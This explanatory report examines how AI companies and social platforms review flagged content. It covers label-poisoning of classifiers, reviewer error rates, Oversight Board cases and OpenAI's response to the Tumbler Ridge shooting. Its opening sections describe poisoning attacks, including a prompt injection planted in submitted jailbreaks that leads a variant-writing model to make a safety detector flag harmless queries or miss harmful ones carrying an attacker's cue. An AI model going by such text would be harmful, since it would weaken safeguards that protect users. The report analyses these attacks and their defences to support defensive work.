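Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, tested a less visible attack, in which every label was correct. The attacker wanted the model to misclassify any image that contained a faint pattern. Hostile images made up 0.5% of the pool, and the system had enough budget to label 10% of it. The table gives results for a set of small photographs in ten categories:

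| How the system chose images to label | Hostile images chosen | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Smallest gap between the top two categories | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Highest entropy | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Lowest confidence in the top category | 95.8% | 48.2% |

With only two labels, such as malicious and benign, the three uncertainty rules would no longer differ. The attack did not noticeably affect accuracy on normal images, so a routine accuracy check would have missed it. But it depended on access to the model's parameters. When the attacker had to work from a different model, the system chose hostile images about as often as it would have at random.

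The best evidence about human labellers comes from Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, in *Double-Cross Attacks*. In a test on their own model, they mixed altered images with normal ones and had crowd workers label them through Amazon's data-labelling service. The workers gave 98.1% of the altered images the label the attacker wanted, and labelled 99.1% of the normal images correctly. The workers weren't careless, because an altered picture of a dog still showed a dog, but the model learned from a pattern that people had no reason to consider.

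### What carries over to a chat service

An attacker needs only an account to add prompts to a chat service's pool. Attackers are less likely to know the detector in detail, because users usually see only whether the service answered. A company that runs a publicly available detector without changing it is more exposed. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' method did not use the model's parameters, but it used up to about 520,000 queries, which a company has a good chance of noticing.

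Frequent mislabelling is likely for borderline prompts, although David Miller and colleagues thought it unrealistic. People seldom mistake a 5 for a 6, but they often disagree about prompts like those in AIMS. An attacker who sends enough borderline prompts can therefore expect some wrong labels without deceiving any particular reviewer. Faint patterns in images have no close equivalent in ordinary prose, because a reviewer can read every word. However, one reviewer may not notice that the same odd phrase keeps appearing in other reviewers' cases.

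In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a training process much closer to a chat service's. In this process, called Rapid Response, a company collects jailbreaks that got past its detector, has an AI model write variants of them, and trains the detector on the variants. Huang and colleagues say that Anthropic's safeguards use Rapid Response. Their simulated attacker could submit jailbreaks but couldn't alter labels or benign examples. The submissions contained a prompt injection aimed at the model that writes the variants.

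Eighteen hostile submissions were enough to supply about 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples. In one test, the resulting detector flagged 98% of harmless questions about professional law. In another, it flagged every harmless question written in HTML, the code used for web pages, but less than 0.3% of questions in each of four other formats. A third version missed 96% of harmful requests that included a cue chosen by the attacker. When the attacker supplied 5% of the training data to target ordinary conversations in general, the detector wrongly flagged 39% to 50% of them, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% without the attack.

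In the experiment, no one read the variants before training. A reviewer who checked even a small sample would probably have noticed ordinary legal questions labelled as jailbreaks. The results are therefore strongest as evidence about companies that don't check the training data their AI models produce.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Email providers have faced attacks on their labels for years. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through. Bursztein doesn't report how far they succeeded.

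On social networks, attackers usually try to get someone penalised. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that made false reports about activists and other public critics of the government. According to *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021), members used real and duplicate accounts to submit hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints against a target. That July, the company had removed a separate Vietnamese group, E47, which mobilised its members to report posts they disliked, according to FX Empire's *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*.

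These cases show that people will organise to misuse a reporting system, but not how often they succeed, because Gleicher doesn't say how many targets lost their accounts. The number of complaints is also a poor measure of the pressure on reviewers, since a platform can combine a thousand complaints about one post into a single case.

Bursztein describes attackers who add fake likes or other fake activity to someone else's legitimate content so that the platform punishes that person. He advises companies not to assume that whoever seems to benefit from abuse is responsible for it.

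There seems to be no public case of anyone manipulating an AI company's prompt queue. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful attempt could look like ordinary disagreement between reviewers or a slightly worse detector, and a company that discovered one would have little reason to publicise it.

### Defences and their costs

Reviewers can get through a flood of prompts faster by grouping near-duplicates. If an attacker sent 5,000 prompts that were reworded copies of 50 originals, reviewers could read three from each group, or 150 in total, and close the rest. But a small change in wording can make a harmless prompt harmful, so an attacker could hide a harmful request among harmless copies. An attacker can also use an AI model to write prompts that don't resemble each other. And a verdict on a group can't justify action against every account in it, because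 people may send the same prompt for different reasons.

A company can also limit how much any one source contributes to the training data. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples from each user, or giving less weight to each additional one. With a cap of three, the 18 submissions in the *Rapid Poison* experiment would require six accounts, which an attacker could easily get because online forums sell accounts in bulk. A cap works better if each account costs money or requires proof of identity. It also discards useful data. If a diligent tester reported 50 new jailbreaks, a cap of three would exclude 47 of them.

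Capping each source's percentage of the data may offer less protection as datasets grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that the number of examples an attacker needs hardly depends on the size of the dataset. A 1% cap allows 60 examples from one source in a dataset of 6,000 but 60,000 in a dataset of six million, so a company should also cap the number of examples from each source.

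Choosing some cases at random makes it harder for an attacker to fill the labelling budget, but a small random share helps only a little. In the flooding example, the attacker's prompts make up about 31% of all flagged prompts. If annotators chose a fifth of their cases at random from the flagged prompts and the rest by uncertainty, the attacker could still take up to 86% of the labels. If they chose half at random, the attacker could take up to 66%.

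In simulations by David Miller and colleagues, mixed selection had almost no downside when there was no attack, but their examples came from two equally common classes. Harmful prompts are rare, so random samples of all traffic contain very few. Random samples of flagged prompts contain more, but they leave out the attacks the detector missed.

Waiting before using new labels gives a company time to notice a sudden burst of similar prompts or a reviewer with odd results. The risk of waiting depends on how fast attacks change. The jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues studied changed so slowly that a delay of a few weeks would probably have done little harm. A completely new attack could do much more damage in that time, but the company can block it with a temporary rule while it checks the labels. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a detector in live use that retrains only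 after a new kind of failure is confirmed, and screens the new data before training on it.

Independent second labels are the best protection against a corrupt reviewer. If three of 55 reviewers worked for an attacker and the company assigned cases at random, they would handle 5.5% of cases under single review. With two reviewers per case, both would be corrupt in only 0.2% of cases. But reviewing every case twice would more than double the number of reviewers needed. A company could save money by checking a random share of each reviewer's work, but it might miss a small number of deliberate errors. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), which is about labels that record which chatbot answers people prefer, describes a way to achieve the same effect as earlier attacks with fewer changed labels.

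Collecting additional labels doesn't help when the attack leaves the correct label unchanged. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues collected three labels for each image, and the workers still gave almost all the altered images the label the attacker wanted.

Before using a new detector, a company can test it on trusted examples that it has kept out of training. Bursztein recommends a curated set of attacks and normal content that every new version must classify correctly. Building this set takes expert time, and the company has to keep updating it as attacks change. The set can also miss damage that affects only a rare kind of prompt. For example, if two of its 2,000 benign prompts are in HTML, a detector that flags everything in HTML would make only two extra mistakes, which could easily be mistaken for chance.

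Running the old and new detectors on the same live traffic, as Bursztein also suggests, is more likely to reveal this. Among a million prompts, the new detector would flag about 1,000 in HTML that the old one allowed, and a person who looked at a few dozen of the prompts on which the detectors disagreed would probably see what they had in common. But the comparison could easily miss a cue that makes the new detector overlook harmful requests, because few people would have combined that cue with a harmful request yet.

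A company therefore also has to check submissions before they influence training. Huang and colleagues tested an AI model as a screen. It missed 10.3% of the hostile submissions and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the genuine ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need to send about 175 submissions to get 18 through, and 175 would be easier to notice than 18. Their second defence was to have a model trained to resist prompt injection write the variants, which reduced false flags on legal questions from 98% to zero. However, they tested both defences only against fixed attacks, and they expect an attacker who adapted to the defences to do considerably better.

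## What content moderation on social platforms shows

Facebook began moderating posts in 2004, and YouTube and Twitter followed within two years, so social platforms have used human review for much longer than AI companies have. The platforms have published figures on their mistakes, and an outside board has examined some of their decisions in detail.

### How platforms organise review

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, screens posts automatically. Its software may remove a post when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and it sends less certain cases to human reviewers (Meta, *How We Review Content*, 2020). Meta ranks these cases by how severe the possible harm is, how fast people are sharing the post, and how likely it is to break the rules (Meta, 2024). A doubtful post that is spreading quickly can therefore come before a clearer violation that hardly anyone will see.

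Before Meta introduced this ranking, reviewers spent most of their time on posts that users had reported. Many of these were trivial or plainly allowed, and decisions about them did little to improve the software. Meta now trains its systems on every decision a reviewer makes, so each decision is both a verdict on a post and a training label, as in the prompt queues described earlier.

Most first-line reviewers have worked for outsourcing companies. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, Barrett (2020) counted about 15,000 people reviewing Facebook and Instagram, 10,000 reviewing YouTube and other Google products, and 1,500 at Twitter. Facebook refused to let him visit its review sites, so his account of the work comes largely from former moderators, some of whom were suing the company.

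One of them, Valera Zaicev, reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics. In Facebook's own Dublin offices, he handled 60 to 80 cases a day and could consult the company's regional specialists. After he moved to a contractor's building, his target rose to 350 a day, which cut the time per case from about seven minutes to less than a minute and a half. His new supervisors didn't know the region's slurs or its terrorist groups, and he said the quality of decisions fell. Facebook told Barrett that its contractors don't enforce quotas.

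Auditors at the contractors rechecked reviewers' decisions, and the usual target was 98% accuracy. A reviewer who correctly removed a post but chose the wrong reason from a long menu was still marked wrong. Reviewers could dispute the auditor's verdict, and one in Florida estimated that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned. At that rate, disputes would raise a score of 94% to 98%. Two of Barrett's interviewees said they lost their jobs because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s, so keeping the job could depend on how well a reviewer argued.

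Some cases get more than one review. For accounts on a special list, which includes some news outlets, Meta has a regional team check an apparent violation and a specialist team confirm it before it removes anything. Ordinary users can appeal after the removal. At YouTube, software flags most suspect videos, and a person judges them before the company acts. A person also handles appeals.

### Three ways to count the same mistakes

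In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted moderators were making the wrong decision in over 10% of cases. Barrett applied a 10% error rate to the three million items that users and software reported each day, and got 300,000 mistakes a day. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes people reviewed every reported item.

According to a newer estimate in Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes large spam attacks and harmful posts that stayed up, and it combines decisions by software and by people.

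By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. It had switched off some automated systems that were often wrong, raised the thresholds of others, and required several reviews before some removals. But a company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgment is no better. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later. If mistakes and removals both fall by half, each removal is as likely to be wrong as before. The two sets of figures cover different places and periods, so they don't show whether that happened.

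Meta has since begun to publish its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026.

Meta's error rate depends on the denominator. About one in ten removals in the third quarter of 2025 was wrong, but Meta could also say that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives the company's counts for the quarter as 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total. Someone deciding how far to trust a particular removal needs the one-in-ten figure, because the other rate mostly reflects how many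 ordinary posts people make.

Meta estimates precision by having people label a sample of removed posts (*Precision*, 2025). A second person may check a label, and a third breaks ties. A removal therefore counts as correct if Meta's labellers, applying Meta's policy, would have made the same decision. Their standards can shift. The measured share of views on Instagram that went to nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and workflow. An AI company that retrained its reviewers could see a similar jump in prompts labelled "malicious" even if users were sending the same kinds of prompts as before.

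### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Regulators' figures come mainly from appeals. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to appeal platforms' decisions about their posts and accounts. By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission.

It would be wrong to conclude that platforms get 30% of decisions wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them by mistake. A fifth of the wrongly treated users appeal, along with 5% of the other 900,000. That makes 20,000 justified appeals and 45,000 unjustified ones. If the platform judges every appeal correctly, it will reverse 31% of them, although only 10% of its removals were wrong. Very different error rates can produce nearly the same reversal rate, and the same error rate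 can produce very different ones:

| Removals that were wrong | Wrongly treated users who appeal | Other users who appeal | Appeals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 2% | 34% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The table also assumes that appeal decisions are always correct. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake, the reversal rate falls while the error rate stays the same. So Anthropic's reversal rate of about 3% doesn't show that its bans are ten times as accurate as the platforms' decisions.

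Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. These bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Users who go this far are an even more selected group. One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned the platform in more than three-quarters of its early decisions, but Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* notes that some of these were default rulings for users because the platform hadn't sent the content. The body also takes complaints about posts a platform left up, as Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains, so some reversals mean the platform removed too little.

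Platforms filed their first reports on a standard EU template in 2026. The template breaks figures down by month, country and type of content, and covers appeals, their outcomes and the use of automated tools, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. This should make platforms easier to compare, but appeals data will still leave out people who were wrongly treated and did not appeal.

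### YouTube with fewer reviewers

In March 2020, platforms sent moderators home because of the pandemic. They didn't want moderators handling private or disturbing material there, so they relied more on software. YouTube's figures for the following quarter are the closest thing to an experiment on removing human reviewers from a large service.

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, and its software had first detected 95% of them, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). That was about twice as many as in the previous quarter but only 27% more than the nearly 9 million of a year before, which Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* gives for comparison. The figures for appeals and extremism come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*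 and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Removals for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

If removals doubled, users appealed about 3% of them in both quarters, so the higher success rate probably didn't come from a change in how readily people appealed. Reinstated videos rose from about 0.7% of removals to 1.4%. The true number of mistakes was presumably higher, since users didn't appeal 97% of removals.

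This is decent evidence that more of YouTube's removals were wrong, but several things changed at once. YouTube had made its automatic rules stricter in areas such as extremism and child safety, as MyJoyOnline reports, and said it accepted lower accuracy there to miss fewer harmful videos. It also added staff to handle appeals, according to The Verge Today, which may have raised the number of reinstatements. Google changed how it counted appeals in June, and people in lockdown may have uploaded different videos. The figures don't separate the effect of losing reviewers from that of the stricter rules, and they don't include the harmful videos YouTube would have missed under looser rules.

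The two changes were connected, however. YouTube said it had to choose between removing too much and removing too little, a choice that reviewers normally let it avoid in doubtful cases. An AI company that sends prompts scoring from 0.3 to 0.7 to human reviewers would have the same problem if those reviewers left. It would have to allow the whole group, block it, or trust another model to sort it. YouTube later brought human moderators back, according to YouGov.

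### Replacing reviewers with newer AI

The software of 2020 was much weaker than today's models, and platforms are now replacing reviewers by choice. In March, Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would rely less on outside contractors over the next few years and switch to newer AI systems wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods. In early tests, one system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped an account takeover by linking a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits, each of which would have looked harmless to a reviewer. Meta specifies that people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

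Language models now handle roughly half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta, and the company plans to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. TikTok is also cutting moderators as it turns to AI, and Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that dismissed workers are contesting the cuts.

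Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays conflicting accounts of the results. Meta says that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Unnamed employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems often misjudge nuance, especially outside English, and that users have a harder time getting mistakes fixed.

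Both could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 9,000 mistakes in 90,000 ordinary cases and 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 cases that depend on satire or local slang. An AI system that makes 20% fewer mistakes on the ordinary cases and 50% more on the others would make 7,200 and 1,500 mistakes respectively. Its total of 8,700 is 13% lower than the reviewers' 10,000, even though the users who most needed careful judgment are worse off. To answer its employees, Meta would need to publish results by language and by type of case.

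Meta's published precision figure for Facebook barely changed between the third quarter of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and Instagram's rose. But the figures end in June 2026, and they combine the new systems with the rest of its moderation.

There seem to be no published figures on backlogs. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that some review teams have lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Whether a smaller team can keep up depends on which cases the AI takes. If it takes the half that a reviewer could handle in one minute each, and the rest need three minutes, the reviewers' work falls by only a quarter. A team cut by half would then fall steadily behind, with only difficult cases left to review.

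Meta trained some of its AI reviewers partly on decisions people made in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Appeals are a good source of careful labels, but they over-represent users who know how to complain. As people decide fewer cases, Meta will have fewer new human decisions for training and checking its models.

### Intent in satire, counter-speech and news

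The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up and funded, can overrule the company on individual posts. The cases it selects are too unusual for estimating error rates, but they are a good record of how reviewers misjudge intent.

The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) describes a Facebook post from January 2022 in which an Urdu-language newspaper in India reported that the Taliban had promised to reopen schools for girls. A user clicked "report post" but never finished the complaint. The click triggered a detector, which sent the post to an Urdu-speaking reviewer. The reviewer removed it for praising a terrorist organisation, and Meta restricted the administrator's account. When the newspaper appealed, a second Urdu-speaking reviewer agreed with the first.

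The post then entered another queue for correcting wrongful removals. Meta ranked that queue partly by how many people were likely to see a post, and this one had about 300 views. Fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on the queue, and nobody reached the post. Meta restored it only after the Board took the case.

Meta's rules allowed news reporting about the Taliban, so both reviewers were wrong. Meta couldn't explain their decisions because it didn't require reviewers to record their reasons. Its internal guidance probably contributed, because reviewers had to remove anything that "makes people think more positively about" a banned group. The Oversight Board pointed out that this makes "praise" depend less on the speaker's intent than on the effect on the audience. An accurate report of a welcome promise could easily meet that definition. An auditor who checked the decisions against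 this guidance alone might have marked both correct.

Meta also told the Oversight Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent, because this reduces bias and keeps decisions consistent across a huge workforce. Users have to make their intention clear, and if they don't, Meta removes the post by default. Meta's argument is serious, given how much reviewers' own beliefs affect their labels. But the default resolves doubtful cases against the speaker. The Board worried that it was leading Meta to remove too much, particularly harming people who regularly report on such groups.

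Satire is similarly hard to judge. In December 2020 a Facebook user in the United States adapted a well-known cartoon of a sweating man who can't decide which of two buttons to press. The user replaced the man's face with a Turkish flag and labelled the buttons "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". Facebook removed the comment as hate speech. Either label would be hateful as a sincere claim, but together they mock people who hold both views. A majority of the Oversight Board found that the comment condemned hatred or raised awareness of it. Some members evidently disagreed, although they had far more time to consider the case than any moderator would.

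Counter-speech often has to repeat the words it condemns, as this comment did. Reclaimed slurs are even harder to judge, because the same word may be affectionate from a member of the group and abusive from anyone else. A reviewer who can't tell who is speaking, and to whom, has little basis for deciding how the word was meant.

After the cartoon case, the Oversight Board told Meta to give moderators access to local teams, enough time to consult them, and an incentive to escalate when unsure whether something was satire. A reviewer with a minute per case and an accuracy target otherwise has little reason to ask for help. Gizmodo reported that Facebook was already developing a framework for judging satire, but for its regional and escalation teams, and was still working out how to apply it at scale. In a later satire case, the Board said that Meta had reported carrying out the recommendation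 but had not published further information.

Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) describes how, after the cartoon case, the company started letting users explain themselves when they appeal. Their explanations give the appeal reviewer evidence that the first reviewer didn't have.

### From posts to prompts

Private prompts are in most ways harder to review than public posts. When Facebook's software misses a threatening post, the person threatened can still report it, but a fraud victim never sees the prompt that produced the phishing email, so usually nobody can report an attack that the detector misses. Prompt injection is a partial exception, because the user may notice the model behaving strangely. An AI company therefore depends more than a platform does on random samples of unflagged traffic, though it faces less risk from organised false complaints.

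Moderators can also read the replies to a post, which can show that a community understood an insult as a joke or that a coded phrase frightened its target. For context, someone reviewing a prompt has only the model's answer and whatever the same user wrote before and after.

Ranking by reach doesn't transfer to AI prompts, because one person reads the answer and the harm depends on what that person does with it. Reviewers therefore have to rank possible attacks mainly by severity. When they decide which mistakes to correct first, the harm to the user is a better guide than audience size, which left the newspaper's post waiting.

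Meta's requirement that users state their intent would also work badly for prompts. Someone who wants to praise the Taliban in public undermines that praise by adding a condemnation, because readers will see it. A fraudster can tell a chatbot that a phishing email is for staff training without making the email less effective, since the victims will never see that claim. A stated purpose is therefore weaker evidence in a prompt than in a post, unless the reviewer can check it against something else.

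Moderators also judge something that has already happened, because a threat or a slur does harm when it appears. A prompt may come before any harmful act, and often no act follows, so the reviewer has to estimate what someone will do. Meta can calculate its precision because its labellers only have to decide whether a post breaks a rule. An AI company could calculate precision for a rule such as "no working phishing kits", but not for a label of harmful intent.

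Random checks would be far more informative than appeals. If about 90% of an AI company's bans were correct under its policy, a fresh review of about 900 randomly chosen bans would estimate that share to within two percentage points. Anthropic's 52,000 appeals can't provide that estimate. The sample would need extra cases from less common languages, because a language with 1% of the bans would contribute only nine. Meta's experience with Urdu suggests that mistakes in such languages can last longest, since few people are available to correct them.

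Requiring reviewers to write down a reason would take a few seconds per case, and is probably more useful for prompts than for posts. If two reviewers both call the phishing request malicious, but their notes show that one relied on the account's history and the other only on the word "bank", the company knows which label to use for training.

One of the Oversight Board's recommendations about penalties also transfers well to AI prompts. In a case about posts from an armed conflict, the Board recommended that Meta should be able, during crises, to suspend strikes against users whose posts break the rules only because their intent is unclear. Meta could still remove the posts. Similarly, the chatbot could decline to write the phishing email without penalising the account, and a reviewer who later saw forty similar requests could still act on the pattern.

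## How AI companies have judged real users' intent

Outsiders know far less about review at AI companies than about moderation at Meta. The companies describe their own procedures and publish a few totals. Most other information comes from press reports about internal discussions and from lawsuits, whose claims are allegations until a court rules on them. The best-known cases involve violence, and the reviewer has to decide whether someone who writes about killing people intends to do it.

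### OpenAI's account of its process

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what the company does when someone may be using ChatGPT to plan violence. Automated systems first look for warning signs in what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. Trained staff then review the flagged conversation, the messages around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it involves people because software can pick up signs of danger without fully capturing intent.

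This description implies that a person assesses every flag. In its general description of content moderation, OpenAI says only that its team "may" review flagged content, which is more plausible given ChatGPT's size.

Reviewers have to judge both whether a user broke the rules and whether the user might commit violence. Someone who asks for bomb instructions to test a jailbreak has broken the rules but is probably no danger to anyone. A user may also be dangerous without having asked for anything forbidden, for example if they describe a grudge against a colleague in more detail each week.

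A reviewer can dismiss a case, give it a lower priority or escalate it. If the user's conduct warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

Staff investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm more thoroughly, assessing the overall risk with structured criteria, which generally means checking the same factors in every case. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The user does not have to mention a target, a weapon and a date, because people who plan violence may not tell a chatbot all three.

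All this is the company's account of how its process should work. It doesn't include the risk criteria, the number of reviewers, how long cases wait or how often reviewers are wrong.

Anthropic's published material is better on totals. An outsider can use its figures for bans, appeals and reversals, discussed earlier, to calculate how often the company reverses a ban on appeal.

Much of what Anthropic has written about review concerns weapons of mass destruction, where cutting off a long series of conversations may also interrupt the weapons project. A person planning a shooting needs very little from a chatbot, so the conversations matter mainly as evidence of the person's intent, and cutting off access may not prevent the shooting.

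### Who reads the chats

A review team mostly finds the kinds of problems it is looking for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company didn't see how many disturbing conversations people were having with ChatGPT. Fraudsters and propagandists use a chatbot as a tool, so their requests often show what they want from it. A person who is losing touch with reality or becoming violent may not request anything forbidden, so a detector that screens for forbidden requests could easily miss them.

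The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to get through millions of messages and cannot keep up. One former worker, Sarah, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. If ten reviewers each handled 200 messages a day, they would need 500 working days, or about two years, to read a million. Automated ranking therefore determines most of what such a team sees, and a low-ranked case may wait until it is too late to help.

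Some people read ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models rather than to look for misuse. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that these people were reading users' prompts, including sensitive personal ones. Their task isn't to decide what a user intends, so counting them as misuse reviewers would overstate the size of OpenAI's safety staff.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

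Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the conversations, according to Christian's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*, which is based on Wall Street Journal reporting. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to both Christian and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which also relies on the Journal.

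OpenAI suspended the account but did not contact the police. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that the activity had not met the company's threshold for a report, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

On February 10, 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people and wounded at least 25. The police identified Van Rootselaar, who was 18, as the suspect. She died at the scene, apparently from a self-inflicted injury. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the company says it had not known about a second account until then.

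Within about two weeks, OpenAI said that it had changed its rules and that under the new ones it would have sent the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that OpenAI published its description of the review process a few days later without mentioning Tumbler Ridge.

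In a more damaging account, plaintiffs in the lawsuits that OPB describes allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found in 2025 that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police. They allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, public policy and political relationships, overruled the investigators.

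OpenAI may have misread her intent, set the threshold for a police report too high, or given the decision to the wrong people. The evidence for each possible error is different.

### Whether reviewers misread her intent

Reviewers evidently took the messages seriously. OpenAI suspended the account, and some employees saw signs of possible real-world violence. The plaintiffs allege that the investigators also judged the threat credible.

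Outsiders could not check that judgment when SFist (2026) wrote about the case in late February, because the exact text of the messages was not public. The phrase "scenarios involving gun violence" could describe a short story, a revenge fantasy or a plan for a particular school. SFist also describes an earlier user who asked ChatGPT what calibre of weapon he would need to set off an explosive, and where to find supplies on his route from Colorado to Las Vegas. Those questions about means and a route are much stronger evidence of a plan than a violent scenario with no practical details.

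The employees may have agreed about her intent but disagreed about whether the risk justified calling the police. For example, they could all have thought that she was fantasising about violence and had perhaps a 2% chance of acting on it, but disagreed about whether 2% was high enough.

### Whether the threshold was too high

To meet OpenAI's threshold for reporting, a threat had to be credible, which is mainly about how likely it is, and imminent, which is about how soon it might happen. About eight months passed between the messages and the shooting, so anyone who concluded in June 2025 that no attack was imminent may well have been right. OpenAI could therefore have applied its rule correctly and still not reported someone who went on to kill.

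Imminence is a reasonable requirement because most people who imagine violence never commit it, and someone who has chosen a date is more likely to be serious than someone who hasn't. The requirement also resembles an exception in American privacy law that lets a communications provider give the government a customer's messages without a warrant if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

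But a distant threat can be as deadly as an imminent one, and is often easier to stop. If reviewers became convinced in June that someone would attack in February, the police would have eight months to investigate, remove weapons or arrange help. Under a strict imminence rule, the reviewers would have to wait to report the threat. If the company had already suspended the account, it might never see the later messages showing that the attack was near.

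A company can reasonably suspend an account without reporting its owner, because a police report can do a person far more harm than a suspension and should require stronger evidence. In this case, though, the suspension probably protected very few people. A gunman hardly needs the help that was cut off on the first account, and the second account shows how little a ban can achieve even on the company's own service.

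OpenAI's newer test still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, but OpenAI says reviewers can now find one even when the user hasn't discussed a target, means and timing. Reviewers therefore need less evidence than before. OpenAI also says the new rules would have caught this case, so presumably either its staff now interpret "imminent" broadly or the messages were more alarming than the public descriptions suggest.

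A lower threshold also sends more harmless people to the police. Suppose reviewers escalate 1,000 users, five of whom would go on to attack someone. Under a strict threshold, the company reports 50 users, including one of the five. Under a looser one, it reports 200, including three:

| Threshold | Users reported | Future attackers reported | Others reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 1 | 49 |
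| Looser | 200 | 3 | 197 |

The looser threshold gives the police a chance to stop two more attackers, but it also means reporting 148 more people who would never have hurt anyone. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the police respond to the reports. Many people would accept 74 discreet background checks for a chance to stop one more attacker, but they might not accept 74 visits by armed officers.

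### Who could decide

The plaintiffs allege that Altman and Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs, approve decisions about referring safety concerns to the police. If so, the investigators who had assessed the conversations lacked the authority to report them. The Decoder also attributes the decision to management, but doesn't name anyone.

OpenAI's public statements don't settle who decides whether to refer a case to the police. According to Gizmodo's summary of an earlier statement, a human reviewer who found an imminent threat to others could refer the case, which sounds as if reviewers made the decision. In the April description, OpenAI says only that "we notify law enforcement".

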